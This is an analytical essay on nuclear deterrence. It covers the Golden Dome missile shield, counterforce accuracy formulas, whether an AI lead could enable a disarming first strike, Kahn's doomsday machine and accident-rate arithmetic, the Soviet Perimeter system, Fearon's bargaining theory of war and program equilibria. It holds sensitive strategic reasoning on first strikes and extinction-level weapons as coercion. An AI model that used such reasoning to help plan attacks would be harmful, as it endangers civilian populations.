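The United States is trying to build a national missile shield called Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against all missile attacks, including those from Russia and China. On 17 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a plan that starts with a narrower goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technologies that are not ready yet, such as directed-energy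 weapons. Protecting leaders does more to preserve the ability to retaliate than to protect cities, so that part of the plan should worry Russia and China least.

Interceptors in orbit are the more threatening part, and the most expensive. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the orbital layer making up about 70% of the acquisition cost. Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the 7,800 orbital interceptors in the budget office's design could engage only ten targets at once. Engaging ten targets makes little difference to an attack with hundreds of warheads, but it could matter a great deal if a first strike had left only twenty. The budget office did not expect the system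 to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the office called the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on what adversaries believe the shield can do.

In early December 2026 it was far from certain that anyone would build the orbital layer. Guetlein had announced in August that 12 contractors had passed ground tests. But Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and four other firms from parts of the competition for falling short in the first evaluation. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports that Guetlein will not go ahead with orbital interceptors if they cost too much, and that the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, doubt that the country needs the shield.

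Rivals are responding anyway. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that even a useless shield raises the danger, because other states have to plan for what it might become. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to earlier American missile defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that no missile shield could stop. China has demonstrated technology for sending a warhead through low orbit so that it arrives from an undefended direction, and is reportedly considering keeping its long-range missiles on higher alert. In October 2026 Russia and Belarus told the United Nations that they opposed weapons in space, and Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space* reports that they mentioned Golden Dome by name.

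Diplomacy has produced no limits so far. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

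### The dispute over counterforce

Counterforce means striking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that this is becoming much easier, because accurate weapons can destroy hardened forces and better remote sensing can find hidden ones. Keir Lieber also found that beliefs about the offence-defence balance have little effect on war, but the argument here is about what weapons can do.

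A textbook formula shows why accuracy matters so much against silos. Let R be the distance within which a warhead destroys a silo, and let E be the radius around the aim point within which half of all warheads land. The chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

When R and E are equal, the chance of destroying a silo is 50%. Halving E raises it to 94%, so a strike with one warhead on each of 100 silos leaves about 6 standing instead of 50. Getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb takes eight times the explosive power, because R grows only with the cube root of that power. An attacker that cut E to a tenth could have the same chance of destroying a silo with roughly a thousandth of the explosive power, and might kill far fewer civilians.

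So hardening alone probably can't protect a silo from a rival with very accurate missiles, although C could still launch its own missiles before the rival's arrived. Accuracy doesn't help A against submarines and trucks unless A knows where they are.

Stefanick thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. One reason is that no algorithm can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, since a detector sensitive enough to catch faint signals also raises more false alarms. The submarines' side can also confuse detectors with jamming and decoys. The other reason is that sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than in an enemy's waters, so they will probably help a country protect its submarines before they could help an enemy find them.

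Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI that processes passive sonar data improved detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Fluid Foundations*, an article on ocean transparency and nuclear stability, is less reassuring. It notes that much of the progress in ocean sensing now comes from civilian work such as climate research, and that this could make the sea more transparent than ever.

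Given present technology, Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger argument about submarines, but their forecasts cover decades and C wants to survive for a thousand years.

On land, C can protect its missiles cheaply. If it has 20 missile trucks and builds 180 dummies that A can't tell from the real ones, A has to destroy 200 vehicles. C can also cover stretches of road with netting. Command links may be the weaker point, because C can't hide a radar station in the ocean as it could a missile submarine. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accuracy and remote sensing have reduced the survivability of command and communications more than that of the weapons themselves.

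### Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail that it could. A successful first strike would have to prevent C from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, trucks and silos, and stop any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible and that the obstacle has been cost. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that scan the oceans with radar and lasers, drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

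The premise about cost is the strongest here, because it doesn't depend on an implausibly good new sensor. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so the side building missiles wins any spending contest. If the interceptor's price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000, the side building interceptors would win. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor cost $1 million, the same as a missile, and C can add cheap decoys.

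Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to derive from the figures. At the two launch companies that Pimpale examines, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their original level. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and suppliers. As a reason to expect some of it, Pimpale notes that a device satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Similar savings throughout the supply chain might bring the total reduction to tenfold, but that assumes much more than the automation of engineers.

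The submarine part of the case also conflicts with Sanchez's finding that sensors in space bring no real gain. Cheap satellites don't help if they can't detect submarines. Pimpale cites research in which radar detected the wakes of moving submarines "in certain conditions", but accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily. That is why the plan needs so many underwater drones.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will disarm a nuclear power. Their best premise is that the attacker has to succeed everywhere at once in an operation it can't rehearse. A can test a new missile, but it can't test its software against C's real command network, because C might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even if the system were right about each of ten submarines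 99% of the time, independently, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one escaped, before counting missiles on trucks and in silos.

AI can also help the hider. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that it could feed false images into an enemy's satellite data, or steer underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are old, simple devices that can work without a network, so an AI system can't hack them directly. They are less sure that the systems that send launch orders are safe from hacking. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, perhaps by delaying C's response while A hunts for C's submarines and trucks.

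Much of the disagreement is about whether a rival would have time to respond. Stefanick expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their sensors roughly in parallel, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect a threatened state to respond. Pimpale's scenario requires a lead so large that the rival can't keep up. Very fast AI progress might create such a lead, and Lalwani accepts that it could change the answer. Surveys of known technology can't rule out new inventions by a far more capable AI. But A would still have to build and launch the satellites, drones and interceptors, and C would see many of the launches. The danger is greatest for a state that can't afford to respond or doesn't know about a flaw in its command network.

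### Signs that retaliation is becoming unsafe

A rough sum shows what observers should watch. Let N be the number of C's warheads, s the share that would survive a first strike, c the share of survivors that would receive a launch order, and I the number that A's shield can stop. The number that reach A is

N × s × c − I

or zero if that is negative. With 200 warheads, s at 0.3, c at 0.8 and a shield that stops 20, the answer is 28. If s falls by half, the answer falls to 4. Small changes in survivability or command can therefore do a lot of damage once a shield exists, and C's planners should worry well before any one term looks desperate.

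N and I are the easiest to estimate from outside. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, and nobody can hide thousands of interceptors in orbit. A limit on missiles ready for use would help, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests China might accept New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. Checking compliance without formal inspections would be harder.

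The share that would survive, s, is mostly secret, but C can test part of it by sending its navy to look for its own submarines, much as the Americans did when they tracked the George Washington. It should test especially for weaknesses the whole fleet shares, such as dependence on a single port, propeller design or communications system. It can also watch for new radar satellites, underwater drones that loiter near its ports, and rival submarines that turn up near its own too often to be chance. A rival that has learned to follow the fleet will try to hide it, so a year without these signs is only weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

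To estimate c, C can run exercises in which it switches off its main command posts and counts how many crews still receive a valid order. Outsiders seldom see the results.

A government's actions can also show that it doubts its ability to retaliate. Pimpale expects a state with such doubts to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that such states are also the most likely to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026) tentatively suggests that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

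None of these signs is conclusive. A state may build more missiles for prestige, or raise its alert level because it wrongly believes a rival's shield will work. That mistaken belief would still be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its weapons may launch them on a false alarm.

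## Extinction-level weapons as a means of defence

A shield can stop missiles and a good enough search can find submarines, but neither would protect A from a weapon that C could set off at home and that would kill everyone on Earth.

C's size would also stop mattering. In an ordinary war, the damage C can do to A depends on how many troops and missiles C has. If C can kill everyone, A stands to lose everything, whether C holds 80 of the 300 units or 8. Growing its economy wouldn't protect A, because it would only have more to lose. In principle, an extinction-level weapon could therefore protect a weak power however far ahead the strong ones pulled.

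The two Koreas are a real but milder example. Assadi's figure of one twentieth understates the gap between them. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026), the Bank of Korea estimates the North's national income at 1.8% of the South's, or about one fifty-fifth. Yet Assadi judges that the North has far more political influence than its economy alone would give it, and suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have real leverage over one with the other 95%. North Korea can't kill everyone in the world, or even everyone in the South, so its case supports only the weaker claim that a poor state can threaten a rich one with more damage than the rich one will accept.

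### Kahn's doomsday machine

The best-known proposal comes from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, who thought nobody should build it. In *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*, Kahn (1960) imagines that the United States spends $10 billion on a device that could destroy the Earth and buries it thousands of feet underground. A computer linked to sensors all over the country sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would die along with everyone else. Kahn stresses this because most deterrents kill a country's population and may spare the leaders who ordered the attack.

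Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six qualities, and thought the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed system on the first five.

| A deterrent should be | How the machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything people can devise |
| Inexorable | Almost impossible to destroy in time, since the trigger signal outruns the blast, and no human being has to find the nerve to retaliate |
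| Persuasive | Even a simple-minded opponent can understand it |
| Cheap | Probably cheap compared with existing weapons budgets |
| Not prone to accidents | Still too risky to accept, but simpler and so probably safer than missiles and bombers spread over many sites |
| Controllable | Fails, because nobody can step in after the fifth explosion |

Kahn rejected the machine because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and do so too automatically. He thought that giving people control of the trigger wouldn't help enough, because no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He also thought most decision-makers would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than build the machine. In two years of briefings, senior officers and officials rejected the idea, and its few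 admirers were mostly scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

Kahn also considers a version meant to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would rush to publish its own list, and the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to build such a machine. Even with a single list, nobody could write rules clear enough to cover every case, and the first disagreement about what a rule meant would end the world.

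Kahn used the machine partly to criticise real policy. Air Force Magazine's introduction to *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt from the book *On Thermonuclear War*, explains that he was attacking the orthodox view that any nuclear war would be all-out and unstoppable. Kahn also described a milder arrangement, the Suicide Pact Machine, in which each side leaves its own people undefended so that an attack means death for both. This is close to MAD, and Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form.

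In a book excerpt on the website of the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn, recalls that in 1961 Kahn was certain nobody had built such a machine or ever would. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, which partly resembled one but used only ordinary nuclear missiles.

### Weapons that might qualify

No known weapon would be certain to kill everyone. The usual candidate in Kahn's day was the salted bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread as much lasting radioactivity as possible. Time magazine reported an analysis by the physicist W. H. Clark, who thought middle-sized countries could afford weapons that would kill most of humanity. Killing everyone would take a major effort by a great power, and even then some people would probably survive deep underground. According to Ellsberg, the physicist Edward Teller denied that killing everyone was feasible.

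These survivors weaken the strategic argument. Shelters cost money, and A has more money than C. If A can save its government and a tenth of its people, how much it loses depends on its wealth again, and its leaders may no longer expect to die.

Engineered pathogens have the same weakness, since a rich state could close its borders and stockpile protective equipment. They also make poor threats because nobody can test whether a pathogen would kill everyone, so A might gamble that C's wouldn't. C could hardly advertise its pathogen, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons, but keeping it secret would mean it couldn't deter A. A laboratory leak could also start the catastrophe accidentally.

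Vacuum decay is purely speculative, and nobody knows whether it is possible, let alone whether anyone could cause it. Some physical theories allow that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a change to a more stable one, once started, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Distance and shelters, which might save some people from bombs or disease, would be useless against it. A commenter on *Can Goodness Compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, worries that vacuum decay might let someone with few resources destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere. The commenter is otherwise hopeful, and puts the chance that defence mostly has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%.

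### The accident rate that C could accept

Suppose, then, that C could build a device that really would kill everyone. Without it, C faces a 1% chance of conquest each year, which it counts as a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 1 a year. With the device, the chance of an attack falls to 0.01%, but any use costs C 1,000, whether an attack or an accident sets it off. If a is the yearly chance of an accident, C's expected loss with the device is

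(0.0001 + a) × 1,000

The device is worthwhile for C only if this is less than 1, so the accident rate, a, must be below 0.0009, or 0.09% a year. That is about one accident in 1,100 years.

Even if the device deterred every attack, the limit would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%. The limit depends far more on how much worse extinction is than conquest, which the example puts at ten times. If C thinks extinction is a hundred times worse, any use counts as a loss of 10,000, and even a device that never has an accident is no better than having none. People who expect A to massacre or enslave them may put the ratio near one and want the device badly, while those who expect an unpleasant occupation that their grandchildren might outlive should not want it.

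It would also be very hard to show that the accident rate was low enough. If C relied on the device's record alone, it would need about 3,300 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.09% a year. Fifty years without an accident would rule out only rates above about 6%. C would instead have to trust its engineers' analysis of a system that nobody can test from end to end. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, notes that most people who were asked chose a system that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack over an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war.

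### Everyone else's losses

C's calculation leaves out the people of A and B, who would die too. Kahn warned against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation over a quarrel between two other countries. Wohlstetter quotes him as saying that many of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world."

Suppose that each power's loss from extinction is in proportion to its resources. C holds 80 of the 300 units and loses 1,000, so the three together lose 3,750. If the device has to be worth it for all three, and C's conquest would cost the others nothing, the highest acceptable accident rate is

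1/3,750 − 0.0001

which is about 0.017% a year, less than a fifth of what C would accept on its own account. If C held only 8 units and still counted its own losses as 100 and 1,000, the total loss would be 37,500. The 0.01% risk of an attack would then cost the world 3.75 a year, to save C a loss of 1. The device therefore appeals most to weak states, and theirs are the hardest to justify to anyone else. B might lose something if A conquered C, which would raise the limit a little. Counting the future generations who would never be born would lower it enormously.

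The other two powers may also own such devices. If all three powers face the same 1% risk of conquest, and each device has an accident rate of 0.05%, well below C's limit, then each device has a 0.06% chance of going off each year. Every power then bears an expected loss of 0.6 from each device, whoever owns it.

| Number of powers with a device | Yearly loss for a power that has one | Yearly loss for a power that doesn't |
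|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | – |

A power loses 0.4 less a year if it builds a device, whatever the others do. But if all three powers build one, each loses 1.8 a year, compared with 1 if none do. Three owners are better off than they would be with no devices only if the accident rate is below about 0.023%. With ten owners, each would be only as well off as with no devices, even if accidents never happened.

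A treaty could keep all three from building extinction-level weapons, but each would have to trust the inspections. Kahn thought a nuclear power could easily hide hundreds of bombs from inspectors, and with weapons of this kind a single hidden device would be enough.

### Blackmail and smaller owners

Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, mainly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. He saw the danger in a third country that was rich and skilled enough to build one and desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. His leading candidate was China, within a decade or two. Wohlstetter thinks China turned out better than Kahn feared and suggests Iran, Pakistan and North Korea instead.

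Such a country probably wouldn't demand obedience by threatening instant extinction. It might do its damage gradually, so that it could prove its resolve without killing itself. Kahn's example is a state that cools the Earth by five degrees a year through a process that only it can reverse, while a doomsday machine protects it from attack. Kahn thought it more likely that the machine's owner would use its safety from attack to bully its neighbours, and would destroy two or three cities of any great power that interfered.

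Assadi's broad use of "defence" becomes misleading here. A wall only protects C's land, but a doomsday device also shields C while it seizes a province from B, because B can't safely hit back hard. Ordinary weapons can have a similar effect on a small scale. When North Korean artillery killed four people on the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, the South responded only with shellfire of its own.

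Kahn reported that many scientists expected doomsday machines to become much cheaper. If they do, their owners might not be states. This fear is behind Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance first become much better. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. Among billions of people, a few would use it even if it meant their own deaths.

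Deterrence doesn't work on those few. Even if almost every owner is sane, having many owners can make the weapon's use likely. If each owner independently has a 0.01% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is 0.03% with three owners and 63% with 10,000. C needs the device to be cheap enough for a weak power but too expensive for everyone weaker, and it can't stop the price from falling further.

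Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn holds a black ball. If it does, the remedy would be very thorough surveillance and an authority able to make every country carry it out. A, B and C could achieve this only through a treaty so strict that it would almost be a singleton.

### When lesser punishment is enough

C may not need to threaten everyone, because a much smaller threat can deter A. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 90, any chance of retaliation above 10% was enough to deter A. Raising the loss to 9,990 lowers that threshold to 0.1%. The extra destruction matters only if A puts the chance of retaliation between 0.1% and 10%.

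Kahn thought that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. Vick's example of air travellers, who treat a small enough chance of death as zero, suggests the opposite. Kahn also doubted that governments that would reluctantly risk 100 or 200 million deaths would choose a system that risked one or two billion, even if it made deterrence more reliable.

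The trade-off also changes if the alternative to the device is an ordinary deterrent, rather than no deterrent as assumed so far. Suppose that ordinary nuclear missiles would cut the yearly risk of attack from 1% to 0.1%, that they also have a yearly accident rate of 0.1%, and that any nuclear war would mean a loss of 200 for C. C's expected loss is then 0.2% of 200, or 0.4 a year. The doomsday device does better only if its accident rate is below 0.03%, a third of the original limit. The limit is this low even though the example follows Kahn in letting the device be safer than the missiles.

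North Korea's history suggests that the threat of lesser punishment can deter invasion. Between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, it relied on its army, its artillery and its alliance with China, and nobody invaded it. It's hard to say how much each contributed, and the alliance may have mattered most.

The case for the device is stronger if A can destroy or intercept everything else C has. But C could usually try decoys, truck-mounted missiles or closer ties with B first, and none of these could kill everyone by accident. Kahn could easily imagine a crisis in which a country desperately wished it had a doomsday machine, but he expected the crisis to end long before anyone could build one.

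## Making threats that others believe will be carried out

Suppose that A has destroyed C's cities, and that one of C's submarines is still at sea with 200 warheads. C had threatened retaliation to prevent the attack, and the threat failed. Firing now would kill millions of people in A without saving anyone in C, and might bring another strike on C's survivors. If A's leaders expect the submarine's commander to reason this way, they will expect no retaliation, however many warheads C has.

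So the chance that C retaliates, r in the earlier inequality, is the chance that some of its weapons survive multiplied by the chance that someone uses them. Submarines and decoys raise the first number but not the second, which nobody knows. Anger, training and habit might be enough to make a crew fire. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The exercise included a briefing on a hypothetical war in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens.

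### Schelling's answers

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight.

A state can also hand the decision to someone else. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) credits Schelling with observing that a commitment device can improve a player's outcome, and gives the example of a player who delegates the game to an agent with an irreversible instruction. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin worked in a related way. It was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but if it had died fighting, the United States would have found it very hard to stay out of the war.

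Both methods work only if the other side can see the commitment and believes nobody can undo it. If C can secretly cancel its order to the submarines, A may assume that C will.

For threats too terrible to be believable, Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance". Say that A has seized a border province worth 10 to A and 15 to C, and that a nuclear war would cost each of them 90. C would never choose to lose 90 over something worth 15. But it can put its missiles on alert and send troops to the border, which might create a 12% chance that the crisis gets out of hand. That risk costs C 12% of 90, or 10.8, which is less than the province is worth to it. A can now expect

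0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2

from holding on, so it should withdraw. C doesn't have to convince A that it would decide to start a nuclear war. It only has to convince A that frightened people with alerted weapons make mistakes.

The method favours whoever cares more about the stakes, which is often the defender. But the risk has to be real, and over a long period it adds up. If A and C go through ten crises and run the full 12% risk in each, the chance of at least one war is 72%.

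### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union had to plan for an attack that killed everyone authorised to order retaliation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the procedure for ordering a launch. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. If radars or satellites report an attack, the country's leader confers by secure line with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They can then send a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not launch any missiles. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering retaliation.

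If the leaders die while waiting, a reserve command post can give the launch order once it has confirmed the explosions and established that the leaders and the main command centre are gone. The Perimeter communication system then fires missiles carrying radio transmitters, which send the order directly to the silos.

Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. In the 1980s, Soviet planners did discuss an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period and disclosed to the enemy. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. The former officials quoted by Burr and Savranskaya disagree. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets judged automatic triggers "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them, but several others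 said an automatic trigger was in place for use only in crises. The documents seem better evidence than the officials' memories, so Perimeter probably delegated the decision to officers in a bunker rather than automating it.

Even so, delegation may have made the Soviet Union safer. Leaders who know that others can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on the first warning. The designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

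Perimeter was flawed as a threat, however, because a commitment can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. RBC's *What Is the "Dead Hand" ("Perimeter") System and How Does It Work* dates the system's entry into service to January 1985 and its first public description to a *New York Times* article in 1993. American intelligence had noticed a pair of test launches in November 1984, but Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures to Washington.

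Russia is more open about the system now. Adevărul quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces confirming in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, reports that British and Danish journalists traced large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024 to a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. In the full title of *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig answers that it never went away.

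### Why rational states fight

Believable threats affect what states will settle for. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each between $31 and $69.

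More generally, let p be A's chance of winning a war against C, and let a and c be the costs of war to A and C, all as fractions of the amount in dispute. Both prefer peace as long as A's share lies between

p − a and p + c

Since war always costs something, this range always exists. Fearon argues that rational states can miss it for two main reasons.

The first is private information. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split of $100 satisfies both. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two estimates add up to nearly 150%, and Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would not have believed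 a boast and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

C has the same difficulty with its submarines. Assadi notes that a state may be unable to prove that it could retaliate without making its retaliation easier to prevent. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually let C prove that it has enough missiles at sea without revealing where they are. Nobody has shown how to do this for a fleet. In the meantime, C may have to build its reputation by fighting. Fearon cites Finland and the Chechens as small nations that fought losing wars to show that they were hard to subjugate.

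The second reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

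Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if C does. A peaceful settlement can hold without outside enforcement only if

f − s < a + c

If war costs each side 0.2 and striking first raises A's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, no settlement holds. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. The leaders of July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years.

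Changes in power cause a more common commitment problem. If C avoids a war by giving A 10 units of resources, A then has 130 to C's 70, and the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to almost 1.9. A can promise to ask for nothing more, but next year it will be in a better position to demand another 10. C may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's causes, and especially this one, would make a pre-emptive war more likely as one state approached superintelligence.

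Fearon also considered a third explanation for war, that some prizes can't be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too, because states could draw lots for the prize if the loser could commit to accepting the result.

*The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, adds "costs of peace" to the list. These costs matter a great deal in a standoff that is supposed to last for centuries. If A has to spend 2 units a year guarding against C, and a war would cost 50 units and settle the matter for good, guarding costs more than the war if the standoff lasts more than 25 years.

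Secure nuclear forces change these calculations. If A and C would each lose five times the value of what is in dispute by going to war, each would accept any split, even one that gave it nothing, rather than fight. Striking first can't raise A's chances enough to make war worthwhile. MAD makes nearly any bargain better than war but doesn't determine which bargain the two sides reach, so each has a strong reason to commit itself to a position before the other does.

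### Programs that read each other

Computer programs might solve the commitment problem, because a program can be open to inspection and will follow its code. Suppose A and C must each decide, once and at the same time, whether to build first-strike weapons. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | C holds back | C builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

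This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and C each gain by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a piece of text that other programs can read. Let both players submit this one:

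*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, build.*

The texts match, so both sides hold back and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts no longer match, C's program builds, and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium. Each side can therefore make an enforceable promise to hold back if the other does, even though they play the game only once.

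Tennenholtz proves a much more general result. The other players can't force a player's payoff below a certain level, which is 1 in this game. Any achievable outcome that gives every player at least that much is an equilibrium of some set of programs. With three or more players, each program checks all the others and punishes any player whose program differs. The proof covers only one player cheating at a time, so it gives C no assurance if A and B change their programs together.

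The players may not reach the good equilibrium. If both submit a program that always builds, neither can gain by switching, and both get 1. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is also fragile, since one extra space in the text would cause an arms race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how two quite different programs can cooperate. Each searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that a proof of cooperation exists if the programs can prove that such a proof would lead them to cooperate.

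A program can also run the other one to see what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever unless each sometimes acts without running the simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that these programs can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

Kalai and colleagues extend the idea from programs to commitment devices in general, such as contracts, advertisements or lawyers. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse and sometimes better, so both do, and the divorce is amicable. They prove a "commitment folk theorem" that for any two-player game, there is a set of commitment devices that can produce every achievable outcome in which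 each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum. The devices are voluntary, so a player who declines to use one can still play the original game.

The theorem also covers prizes that can't be divided. In another of the paper's games, two players who both fight get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. The devices can hold a lottery in which each secretly picks 0 or 1 at random. One player takes the prize if the picks match and the other takes it if they differ, so neither can shift the odds alone. Each player's expected payoff is 5. If one player submits a device that doesn't follow the lottery, the other device fights, and the player who submitted it gets at most 2. States contesting an indivisible prize would need a binding lottery like this one.

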